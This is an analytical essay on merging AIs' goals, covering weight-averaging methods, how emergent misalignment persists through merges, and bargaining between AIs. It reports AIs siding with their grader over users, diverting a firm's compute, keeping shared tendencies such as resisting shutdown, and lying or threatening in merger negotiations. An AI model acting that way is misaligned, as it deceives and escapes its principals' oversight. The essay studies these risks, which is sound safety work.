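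A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gave the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. This seems right for an agent whose goal is that the wall end up blue, but it is less clear for one whose goal is only to act on whatever it wants at the time.

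Another participant pointed to work by the computer scientist Tom Everitt and colleagues that distinguishes the two kinds of agent. An agent that judges the future by its current goal will resist changes to that goal. An agent that judges each future moment by the goal it will have then would rather switch to a goal that is easy to satisfy. The merged systems in most of the theory are of the first kind, because their utility functions cover everything that will ever happen. This does not settle whether training would produce such a system.

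*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason to expect both parents' goals to survive. It argues that a superintelligence would keep several values rather than reduce them to one, because having several makes it more adaptable in an unpredictable world. But this is no reason to keep any particular balance between them. A system that valued adaptability might keep both paperclips and staples as goals but change how much weight it gives each.

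A successor that resets its weights has a reason to rewrite itself even if it judges the future by its current goal. In the hotel example, the system calculates at the start that the two-year plan is worth 14.11, but that it will get only 13.50 if it keeps recalculating with equal weights. It would do better to remove the reset and commit to the plan, in which case Alice would gain 0.89 and Bob would lose 0.28. If Bob had insisted on the reset to protect his influence, the system would have a reason to remove that protection as soon as it started running.

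## What happens when two trained networks are merged by averaging their weights?

Averaging two networks' weights doesn't require a description of what each parent wants, such as a utility function or a set of probabilities, which the theories so far need. An engineer combines the weights directly, then runs the merged system to find out what it does.

### Adding and averaging changes

Developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing base model a little further on chosen examples. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, the set of changes fine-tuning made to the weights, calculated by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Adding a task vector to the base model restores the fine-tuned model, and adding two task vectors to the base model gives a model that can do both tasks. An engineer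 can also multiply a task vector by a number to strengthen or weaken its effect, or subtract it to try to remove a behaviour.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in one parent and 0.49 in the other. The two changes are +0.03 and −0.01. The parents' average is 0.51, which is the base value plus half of each change. Because the changes have opposite signs, they partly cancel.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a way to reduce such cancelling. Their method has three steps:

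1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and adopt the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, and ignore the others.

In the example, if both changes survive trimming, their total is +0.02. Because the total is positive, the merge keeps the first parent's change of +0.03 and discards the second parent's. When there are only two parents and they change a weight in opposite directions, the merge always keeps the larger change.

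A merged model usually loses some skill. When Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5-large, a language model, on different tasks, the copies scored an average of 88.8, each on its own task. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. Merging the separate copies by plain averaging produced a model that scored 59.6, while merging them with TIES, the team's own method, produced one that scored 76.9.

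### Why the parents need a common base

Averaging makes sense only if the weights at each position do the same job in both networks. Suppose a tiny network receives two positive numbers, x and y, and has two internal units. In one network, the first unit copies x, the second copies y, and the output is the first unit minus the second. In another, the first unit copies y, the second copies x, and the output is the second unit minus the first. Both networks compute x − y, but the network made by averaging their weights always outputs zero. Each of its units computes (x + y)/2, and the weights connecting the units to the output are both zero because 1 and −1 cancel out.

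*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a layer of n units can have n! different orderings that all compute the same thing. Networks trained separately from random starting points settle on unrelated orderings, so averaging their weights can combine units with different roles. Fine-tuning two copies of one base model avoids this problem because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the base. The copies also tend to stay in the same region of low error, so a network halfway between them usually still works. Engineers can try to match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging, but Song and Zheng note that mismatches can remain.

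Under standard assumptions, the averaged network's error exceeds the average error of the two original networks by at most an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their weights. Doubling that distance quadruples the bound.

Weight averaging is therefore suited to merging closely related networks. Two firms that fine-tune the same openly available model for different purposes could use it. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* come from separate projects, so they would have to build a joint successor or combine their outputs, for instance with a logarithmic pool.

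### Averaging weights does not average goals

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ. One party's reward is −θ², which is highest when θ is 0. The other's is −9(θ − 1)², which is highest when θ is 1. Each party trains its own network to its optimum, and an engineer averages the two weights, which gives θ = 0.5. The rewards there are −0.25 and −2.25, an average of −1.25. If the engineer had instead trained one network on the average of the two rewards, it would have settled at θ = 0.9, where the rewards are −0.81 and −0.09, a higher average of −0.45.

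The second party's reward falls nine times as fast as the first party's when θ moves away from each party's best value. A finished network contains only that best value, so averaging can't account for this difference. Working backwards from the outcome, as with Nash's rule, shows that the averaged value, 0.5, is the best setting for a merged goal that gives the first party nine times the second's weight, even though the engineer gave the two networks equal shares in the average.

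Both parties still do better than if a coin toss chose between the two networks, which would give them expected rewards of −0.5 and −4.5. This comparison is central to the method in *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tunes one network for each reward from the same base and then averages the networks in various proportions. The paper works from two hypotheses. The first is that a merged network scores at least as well on every reward as a lottery between the original networks with the same proportions. The second is that varying the proportions produces the full range of Pareto-optimal results that the training method can reach.

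Their tests with LLaMA-7B, a language model, supported both hypotheses. In one test, they trained one copy to write complete news summaries and another to write factually accurate ones. The merged networks beat the lottery and came close to networks trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards, doing slightly worse on news summaries and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts.

The method needs only one training run for each reward, however many mixtures the developer wants to try. Two principals could therefore compare a series of merged networks and bargain over what each one does, instead of arguing about units of utility. However, the rewards used to test the method were not strongly opposed. In several tests, both reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed only in how they were built.

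### When every average misses the best compromise

With one weight, some mixture of the parents always gives the best joint setting. In the example, a network that is 10% the first parent and 90% the second has θ = 0.9. This is no longer guaranteed when there are more weights, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a network that has two weights, x and y. The two rewards are

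−(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5. The average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), which no mixture of the parents can reach, because every mixture lies on the straight line between (1, 1) and (3, −1).

The average, (2, 0), isn't Pareto-optimal, because both parties would prefer (1.6, −0.26), where their rewards are about −1.95 and −4.15. This happens because the first party cares equally about x and y, while the second cares four times as much about y. A good compromise gives the second party more of what it wants on y than on x, but mixing the finished networks moves x and y by the same proportion. If the two parties cared about x and y in the same ratio, the best compromises would all lie on the line.

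Rame and colleagues proved that their hypotheses hold approximately for simple rewards of this kind. The example shows that the approximation can leave both parties worse off than necessary.

Xie and colleagues propose training each parent on a mixture of the rewards from the start. In the example, one parent trains on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and the other parent does the reverse. Their average is about (2, −0.58), very close to the best setting. They also tested this with LLaMA-2 7B, scoring each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered. On helpfulness against harmlessness, their method scored 1.24 and Rewarded Soups scored 1.06. On two measures of summary quality, the scores were 1.12 and 0.61. Other AI models did all the grading.

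This remedy requires the parties to cooperate before either network is finished, because each must train its network partly on the other's reward. Two AIs with established goals can no longer do this. Parties that can share their rewards could also train a single joint network directly, but merging lets them change the proportions later without retraining.

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, argues that changing a model's weights is an indirect way to control it, because many calculations separate the weights from the output. The paper's method adds a second model that adjusts the merged network's word choices as it writes.

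### A trait that one parent lacks

Language models trained to give bad advice on one subject can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used this effect to study what happens to behaviour that nobody trained for directly when models are merged. They merged adapters, which are small sets of changes added to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and both also made the model broadly misaligned.

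The researchers merged these two adapters in different proportions, then repeated the test with a harmless adapter in place of the financial one. They used a language model to judge the answers, and a person who checked 62 of its judgements agreed with 90% of them.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first row compares the merged model's rate of broadly misaligned answers with the weighted average of its parents' rates. The other rows compare it with the rate for the medical adapter alone.

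| Second adapter's share of the mixture | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second adapter is also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Second adapter is harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected if a lottery chose between the medical and harmless adapters | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Across both base models and all the proportions tested, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of the misalignment that its parents shared. When only one parent was misaligned, an equal mixture kept about 1% of that parent's misalignment. If broad misalignment were a goal that the merged model pursued in proportion to each parent's share, about half of it should have remained.

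Merging in a harmless adapter reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the narrow misbehaviour of giving bad medical advice. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mixture, 37% of the narrow misbehaviour remained, but only 10% of the broad misalignment. The narrow misbehaviour persisted significantly more in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. A developer who merges a suspect model with a harmless one and then checks for broad misalignment might therefore find none, even though the merged model still gives dangerous medical advice.

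The difference also appears without a second adapter. When Zhou and Rodolà randomly deleted 40% of the changes in a single Qwen adapter, about 30% of the narrow behaviour survived, but no more than about 10% of the broad misalignment did. They conclude that the network stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, so that behaviour can survive the loss of more changes.

The merging rule also affects how much of the misalignment survives. In one set of tests, with a harmless adapter making up only 10% of the mixture, plain averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, even though it is designed to preserve what each parent learned.

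### Equal shares with unequal influence

For most of these tests, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the second adapter's changes to match the size of the first's. Without this scaling, one harmless adapter, trained to help find information, removed both kinds of misbehaviour with a share of only 10%. A parent's share in the average is therefore a poor guide to its influence unless the size of its task vector is also known.

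Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues found a similar imbalance between two safety skills in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and another copy to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two copies in equal shares.

The table gives the percentage of requests graded correctly and the percentage of attacks refused. The coin-toss row is the average of the two parents' scores. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which both parents were trained on the same amount of data.

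| Model | Graded correctly | Attacks refused | Graded correctly, equal data | Attacks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Coin toss between the parents | 38.9 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| TIES after random deletion of changes | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

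With plain averaging, refusal fell only from 88% to 81%, while correct grading fell from 77% to about 13%. The first hypothesis behind Rewarded Soups holds for refusal but fails for grading, because grading accuracy is far below the coin-toss figure.

The two task vectors were almost unrelated in direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.011, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. But the refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the other in every layer of the network. When the parents' changes had opposite signs, the refusal parent's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger task vector overwhelmed the smaller one.

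A party can have more influence on the merged network simply because its parent trained for longer or on more data. The refusal parent had seen about 262,000 examples and the grading parent about 9,000. Similarly, when two AIs add up their utilities without first agreeing on a unit, one can have more influence simply because its utilities are on a larger scale.

The second experiment complicates this explanation. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples, which made very large changes to its weights about 40 times rarer. If large changes alone explained the poor grading, it should have recovered, but it stayed at 10.5% with plain averaging and 0.4% with TIES. Only TIES with random deletion improved grading, to 20%, but it also cut refusal to 29.2%, so both parties would have done better with the coin toss.

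Choudhary and colleagues still read the second experiment as support for their explanation, because the balance shifted towards grading under one method. But the retrained parent was also worse at refusing, so the experiment changed two things at once. They did not test the original parents with their task vectors scaled to the same size, which would separate the two effects.

Size is also a better explanation for TIES than for plain averaging, because TIES keeps the larger change wherever two changes conflict, while plain averaging keeps half of each task vector regardless of size. Grading may just be easier to break than refusal. The base model already refused 28.7% of attacks but graded only 0.3% of requests correctly, so the grading parent had to learn grading almost from scratch. The merged models also graded worse than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time.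 This suggests that they often failed to give a usable grade.

Inspecting the merged networks' attention heads would not have revealed that they had lost grading ability. The grading parent needed 76 of its 104 attention heads. Each merged network still relied on between 49% and 65% of those heads, but none graded more than 12.9% of requests correctly.

### Does a larger share buy more of a value?

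Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, merged four parents instead of two. They trained separate adapters for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, using pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Before training, they calculated how each value would change the base model's weights. For about 71% of the weights they examined, at least one of the four changes was in the opposite direction from the others.

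The four values disagreed on 71% of the weights, less than the 87.5% expected from four random directions. Every pair of values was positively related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51, so a small change in the right direction would have improved all four. The 71% figure describes the first step that training would take from the base model, not the finished adapters.

Kim and Lee merged the adapters with a refined version of TIES that gives more influence to changes in line with each value's preferred direction. Merging alone lowered the average score across five tests from 41.2 for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 35.7. In one test of open-ended questions, the win rate fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Further training on the pairs of answers raised the average to 46.4. It reached 49.0 when Kim and Lee also trained the merged model to stay close to the pooled outputs of its four parents.

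The refined merging rule seems to have caused much of the initial damage. A plain average of the same four adapters scored 46.4 with no further training. This fits Zhou and Rodolà's finding that plain averaging does less damage than TIES. Yadav and colleagues found the opposite for T5-large, so neither rule is reliably better.

Kim and Lee also varied the shares in the plain average, which directly tests whether a larger share gives a party's values more weight. They raised one adapter's share from 25% to 40% and lowered the other three to 20% each. Giving helpfulness the larger share reduced the score on one helpfulness test from 59.3 to 57.6. Honesty fell from 67.2 to 65.6 when its share was raised, and instruction-following fell from 34.9 to 32.9. Only truthfulness improved, from 45.0 to 47.6, and it improved almost as much when honesty had the larger share. Some of these differences could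 be due to chance, since scores on the honesty and helpfulness tests varied by up to about three points between training runs. Still, a principal who bargained for a larger share could not have counted on getting more of the value it cared about.

A single trait is easier to control. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to show high or low levels of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They turned each copy into a task vector and added it to the base model at different strengths. The model's score on a personality questionnaire had a correlation above 0.9 with the strength. Agreeableness, for instance, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

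When the researchers added vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58. Randomly deleting some of the changes before merging raised it to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt did better than either, with a correlation of 0.83.

The vectors interfered with each other because they overlapped. All ten had cosine similarities above 0.3, including those for the high and low versions of the same trait. Training the network to be outgoing and training it to be withdrawn changed it in partly similar ways, probably because both taught it to chat in character. Opposite aims therefore need not produce opposite task vectors, and comparing the vectors may not show how much the parent networks' values differ.

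Subtracting a vector did not reliably produce the opposite trait either. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting the vector for a low level of a trait raised that trait, but the scores they report fell in all five cases. Agreeableness, for example, dropped from 4.24 to 3.60 when they subtracted the vector for low agreeableness. The model also became worse at holding a conversation and began to remark that an AI has no feelings.

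### From small models to settled goals

None of these experiments merged two systems with lasting goals that could not both succeed. A model can be both honest and helpful, and it can grade some requests and refuse others. But if one AI's goal is to turn all of the steel into paperclips and another's is to turn it all into staples, no network can achieve both. Merging them might produce a system that divides the steel, pursues only one goal, or pursues neither.

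The language models were also small, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights in the tests on values, personality and misalignment. Many of the parents were adapters, which leave most of the base model untouched. Zhou and Rodolà did not test averaging entire networks, and they leave open whether broad misalignment would still fade first in that case. Choudhary and colleagues averaged entire networks only with the smallest model. An AI that acquired a settled goal through long training might also have moved much further from its base than these lightly tuned models. Song and Zheng's bound would then offer little assurance that the average works at all.

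Parents with opposed final goals might still share other tendencies, such as seeking resources or resisting shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. If these tendencies behave like the misalignment that two adapters shared, the merged network would keep them even if the parents' final goals faded. Finding neither original goal in the merged network would therefore not show that it was safe.

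A fair compromise may be harder to inherit, because neither parent has learned one. Zhou and Rodolà found a comparable gap in models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify that activity and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. In 23.7% of cases, a model trained on both tasks together could discover a secret word that another model was concealing, although nobody had trained it to do so. The parents succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and mergers of the two in at most 12.6%. In one of the base models, no weighted combination of the parents' task vectors could produce 63% of the change made by joint training, measured by squared size. If dividing steel between two goals is a skill of this kind, the parents would have to train a successor to do it.

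## Would the merged goals reflect what either principal wanted?

Two AIs can agree to a merger that suits them both but serves their principals badly. Each AI's goals may already differ from its principal's, and the merger then gives up part of what still matches to accommodate the other AI. Merging weakens errors in goals that only one AI has, but it strengthens errors that both share.

### A model with directions

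An invented example quantifies both losses. It represents a set of values as an arrow of length 1 that points towards what its holder wants. Any outcome within a ball of radius 1 is achievable, and an outcome's utility for someone is how far it lies in the direction of their arrow. An AI that is free to choose picks the tip of its own arrow, which gives it a utility of 1.

Suppose each AI matches its own principal at 0.9, so the principal gets 0.9 when the AI is free to choose. The rest of the AI's arrow points towards an aim its principal doesn't want, which the AI matches at about 0.44 because the squares of the two numbers must add up to 1. Suppose also that the two principals' values are unrelated, so their arrows are at right angles, and that the two unwanted aims are unrelated to each other and to either principal's values.

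If the AIs fight at even odds, each principal has an even chance of getting 0.9 or nothing, which averages 0.45. If the AIs merge with equal weights, the merged system's arrow points halfway between theirs. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles add up to one of length 1.41, so scaling the sum back to length 1 divides each AI's contribution by 1.41. Each principal then gets 0.9 / 1.41 = 0.64. Perfectly aligned AIs would have given each principal 0.71, so here the principals lose more from the compromise than from the misalignment.

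If both AIs have the same unwanted aim, their arrows point in slightly similar directions, and their sum has length 1.54. This gives 0.9 / 1.54 = 0.58 for each principal and (0.44 + 0.44) / 1.54 = 0.57 for the unwanted aim.

| | Separate unwanted aims | One shared unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|
| Each principal, after a fight (expected) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Each principal, after a merger | 0.64 | 0.58 |
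| Each AI by its own values, after a merger | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Unwanted aim, in a parent that has it | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Unwanted aim, in the merged system | 0.31 | 0.57 |

If both AIs have the same unwanted aim, the merger is better for them and worse for their principals. The effect is larger if the principals disagree. If the principals want exactly opposite things, their wishes cancel when the merged system adds up the AIs' utilities, and only the unwanted aims remain. If the shared aim is the only unwanted one, the merged system pursues nothing else.

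The gain from merging rather than fighting depends on the shape of the ball, which lets a system go 71% of the way towards two unrelated goals at once. If the AIs were dividing steel and valued every tonne equally, an even split would give each principal 0.45, the same as a fight would before subtracting the losses from fighting.

### Do AIs share their errors?

AIs from different companies might share the aim of pleasing whatever grades them in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. If two AIs both learned to value high scores of any kind, a merger would strengthen that aim. But if each cares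 only about scores from its own grader, they have different aims.

There is more evidence about shared errors of judgement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

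Combining models with shared errors can make the result worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much each teacher's pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Hardy and Kim then tried giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge and, separately, counting only the ratings on which three models agreed. Neither method improved the match between the ratings and how much pupils learned, and both often made it worse.

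These studies measured judgements, and two AIs could make the same mistakes about facts while wanting different things. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. It found that most pairs of models lean the same way on matters of opinion, especially if they belong to the same family.

A model may lean towards an outcome without pursuing it as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, note that models show preferences their trainers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. But when models were offered outcomes they had said they preferred as a reward for good work, they did no better than when offered unattractive rewards or none. The unwanted aims in the direction model would matter less if they also had so little effect on behaviour. In the weight-averaging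 experiments, however, merged networks kept most of the misalignment that both parents had, which suggests that at least some shared tendencies do affect behaviour.

### Values that are worth something only together

The direction model assumes that a principal who gets 60% of what it wants is 60% satisfied. An example from an online forum shows what can happen when that is false. People want a future that is both happy and varied. Alice builds an AI that preserves only the happiness, Bob builds one that preserves only the variety, and the two AIs merge with equal weights.

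| Future | Value to Alice and Bob | Alice's AI | Bob's AI | Merged system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Happy but boring | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy but varied | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Unhappy and boring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged system gives half marks to two futures that Alice and Bob consider nearly or completely worthless.

This example criticised a proposal by a forum member, who had argued for merging as a kind of insurance. If several teams build AIs and each makes a different mistake, a bargain between the AIs might restore what any one of them lost. He replied that the merged system still ranks the happy and varied future highest, and that losing 50 points should be enough to steer it away from the others. Without a merger, one of the two flawed AIs would take over. He also pointed out that a Nash bargain includes a fairness requirement.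 Nash's rule multiplies the two AIs' gains, so if both start from zero, a future worthless to either scores zero.

In his second example, a good future needs happiness, excitement, social contact and meaning, and is worth nothing if any is missing. One of five AIs has this exactly right, and each of the others ignores a different ingredient. The merged system scores a future with all four ingredients at 100, one with three at 20, and anything less at 0. It has recovered most of the original values, even though four of the five AIs were wrong.

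How well this insurance works depends on how many extra resources the missing ingredient takes. Suppose a happy and varied life takes three times the resources of a happy but boring one, and value grows in proportion to the number of lives. With the same resources, the system built from Alice's and Bob's AIs can create one varied life, worth 100, or three boring ones, worth 150, so it chooses the boring ones. Alice and Bob would value those three lives at only 30. The merged system gives up variety once it more than doubles the resources needed per life, while Alice and Bob would keep variety even if it took up to ten times the resources. Alice's AI alone would use no extra resources for variety. In the example with five AIs, the system would use up to five times the resources to keep an ingredient.

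Merging therefore helps here, but only against mistakes the AIs don't share. If all five ignored excitement, the merged system would score a dull future at 100 and would give up excitement for even the smallest saving.

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to think that many human values work this way. It suggests that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so one bad flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In its toy model, five factors each take a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth is worth nothing in this model, while a merged system that averaged the five scores would rate it 0.8.

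### When a mix of AIs contains what a person wants

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a group of badly aligned AIs can sometimes serve a person well. In their model, a user called Alice consults several AIs, each with its own goal, and then makes her own decision. The paper assumes that some weighted mix of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, is within a small margin of Alice's utility for every action she could take and every possible state of the world, but no single AI's utility has to be close to hers.

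One example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI wants patients to get good treatment but also favours one manufacturer's drugs. Extra sales for one manufacturer are lost sales for the others, so if every manufacturer has an AI that favours it, the biases cancel out when the AIs' goals are averaged.

In one version of the model, Alice tries out the AIs and then signs up with whichever serves her best. Any developer could win her as a customer by offering what a perfectly aligned AI would offer. Suppose the market has settled, so that no developer wants to do this. Then each developer likes the current outcome at least as much as the one a perfectly aligned AI would produce, so any weighted mix of their utilities is also at least as high under the current outcome. One such mix matches Alice's utility to within a small margin, so she can be worse off than with a perfectly aligned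 AI by at most twice that margin.

The condition is likely to hold if there are enough AIs whose errors are independent and average out to zero. With utilities between 0 and 1, ten possible actions and ten states of the world, Collina and colleagues' formula implies that 415 AIs are enough for a 95% chance that their plain average is within 0.1 of Alice's utility for every action in every state. That is a cautious estimate, but it suggests that two AIs provide little protection. Adding more AIs doesn't remove an error they all share.

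Collina and colleagues tested the condition on American opinion surveys. They used answers from nine language models and, for each of the four panels they present, 50 randomly chosen people. For each person, they weighted the models' answers to match the person's on four fifths of the questions, then checked the match on the rest. The best weighted combination was consistently closer to the person's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

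They give larger figures for two tests with 100 AIs, made by giving a language model 100 versions of a prompt. Compared with the best single AI, the best weighted mix cut the squared error by about 52% on moral judgements and by 71% to 75% on film ratings. The moral judgements it had to match came from a language model, and the film ratings from people. A plain average did poorly on both tests, and on film ratings it was worse than the best single AI.

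A merger is unlikely to find the right weights. Collina and colleagues chose theirs to fit one person's known answers, while the weights in a merger would depend on the two AIs' bargaining power and utility scales. The two principals would also usually need different weights. In Collina and colleagues' model, the AIs only give advice, so Alice benefits because she makes the decision and the AIs compete for her business. Merged AIs no longer compete with each other, and the merged system may make the decisions itself.

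Serving several people with one system brings a further problem. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to users with different values. Under a similar condition, every user can do as well as with a perfectly aligned AI if developers can tailor their AIs to each user. This result can fail when each developer must offer everyone the same AI, and in one example the users gain nothing of value from the AIs.

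Competition can also restrain AIs that work for firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AIs that may divert some of a firm's computing power to a task of their own. The more an AI diverts, the more valuable the remaining computing power becomes, which discourages further diversion. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that everyone would suffer, because such a loss reduces the return from useful work more than it reduces the AI's reward from diversion.

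### How much compromise can secure

Even if each AI represented its principal perfectly, the compromise might give each principal nearly everything it wants or very little. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines which kinds of values do well, and whether trade between people with different moral views could lead to a future that achieves at least half of the best feasible value.

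The most promising cases are those in which the principals want different resources. Suppose most people want a comfortable, free society, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they want. Two groups can also share the same resources if one use of them satisfies both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise.

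Compromise helps much less when both parties value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, however much they already have. Each probably has a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, so a use that suits both is unlikely to be much better for either than keeping its own share. Similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in one act.

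A principal whose wants have a limit may need only a small share of a merged system's resources. A government that mainly wants its citizens to live well on Earth could get nearly everything it wants from a system that spends most of its resources elsewhere. But one of the AIs has to bargain for that share. If the government's AI has replaced the government's limited goal with an unlimited one of its own, it has no reason to reserve the share that would have satisfied the government.

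The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that a Nash bargain struck today might give people most of what they want, because their most pressing wants are quickly satisfied. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources, and a compromise would satisfy a much smaller share of them.

Threats can ruin an otherwise good compromise. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he may think the world is worse than if she had never existed. The damage is greatest for people who give harms more weight than benefits. For example, if using resources to cause harm is 100 times as bad as using them well is good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources cancels the value of the other 99%.

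Forethought concludes that, if nobody carries out such threats, compromise could secure most of the achievable value on moral views that put a ceiling on how good the future can be, but probably not on views without one. If some people do carry out threats, the optimistic conclusion holds only for views that have a ceiling, don't weigh harms much more heavily than goods, and allow enough good to make up for harms. Forethought says it has not looked closely into threats, and that writers on the subject publish little because discussing threats may encourage them.

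### Sharing a system or racing to build one

A principal that dislikes the likely compromise should compare it with the likely result of not agreeing. Critch and Russell consider two nations that must decide whether to share one powerful AI or build one each. If they can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may race, leaving each less time to make its AI safe and align it with its own values. Critch and Russell think everyone loses in such a race. They want researchers to develop AI designs that suit joint ownership. Such designs might also let people share systems they would otherwise own separately, such as an office assistant that a whole team controls or a security system that serves several companies or nations.

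The direction model shows when their argument works. If two nations with unrelated values commission a system that matches their agreed compromise at 0.9, each gets 0.64. If they race at even odds and take the same care, each expects 0.45. If rushing lowers each AI's match with its nation to 0.6, each expects only 0.30, and even a nation that was certain to win would get 0.60, less than the 0.64 from sharing. But if racing did not reduce safety, a nation with more than about a 71% chance of winning would do better to race.

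Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that developing AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's, through a joint international project would be feasible and desirable.

The argument for sharing a system is strongest when the principals set the goal themselves and use the time they save to check whether the system has learned it. The argument is weaker if the nations' existing AIs design the shared system, as in the story of Consensus-1. Any unwanted aim those AIs have in common would then be stronger in the new system, and neither nation would have a rival system to fall back on.

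## Can one side tilt the merger, and what can hold both to the terms?

Two AIs negotiating a merger have reasons to cheat each other, whatever their principals want. A bargaining rule takes as given what each side values and what each would get without a deal. But an AI can lie about its values, and it can use threats to worsen what the other side would get without a deal.

### False reports about values

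In the earlier example of A and B, A's utility is its share of a resource and B's is the square root of its share. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives A two thirds and B one third. If B claims that its utility also equals its share, the rule gives each of them half. B's true utility then rises from 0.577 to 0.707, and A's falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

The lie works because Nash's rule favours whichever party minds risk less. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that a party dividing a single good does best by claiming not to mind risk at all, whatever the other party reports. If both do so, they split the good equally. The damage to A is limited, because Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of the utility it reported for getting everything. An honest A therefore keeps at least half of the resource.

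This result assumes that neither party can claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, dropped the assumption, since a party willing to lie has no reason to respect it. A can then claim to like gambling by reporting a utility of 1 − √(1 − x), where x is its share. With this utility, A needs three quarters of the resource to reach 0.5, so Nash's rule gives it three quarters if B is honest. If both claim to like gambling, a coin toss for the whole resource looks better than any division, but it gives each a true expected utility of only 0.5, less than if both were honest. When the two agree on a division, A can end up with anything from half to three quarters, and whoever commits to a claim first has the advantage.

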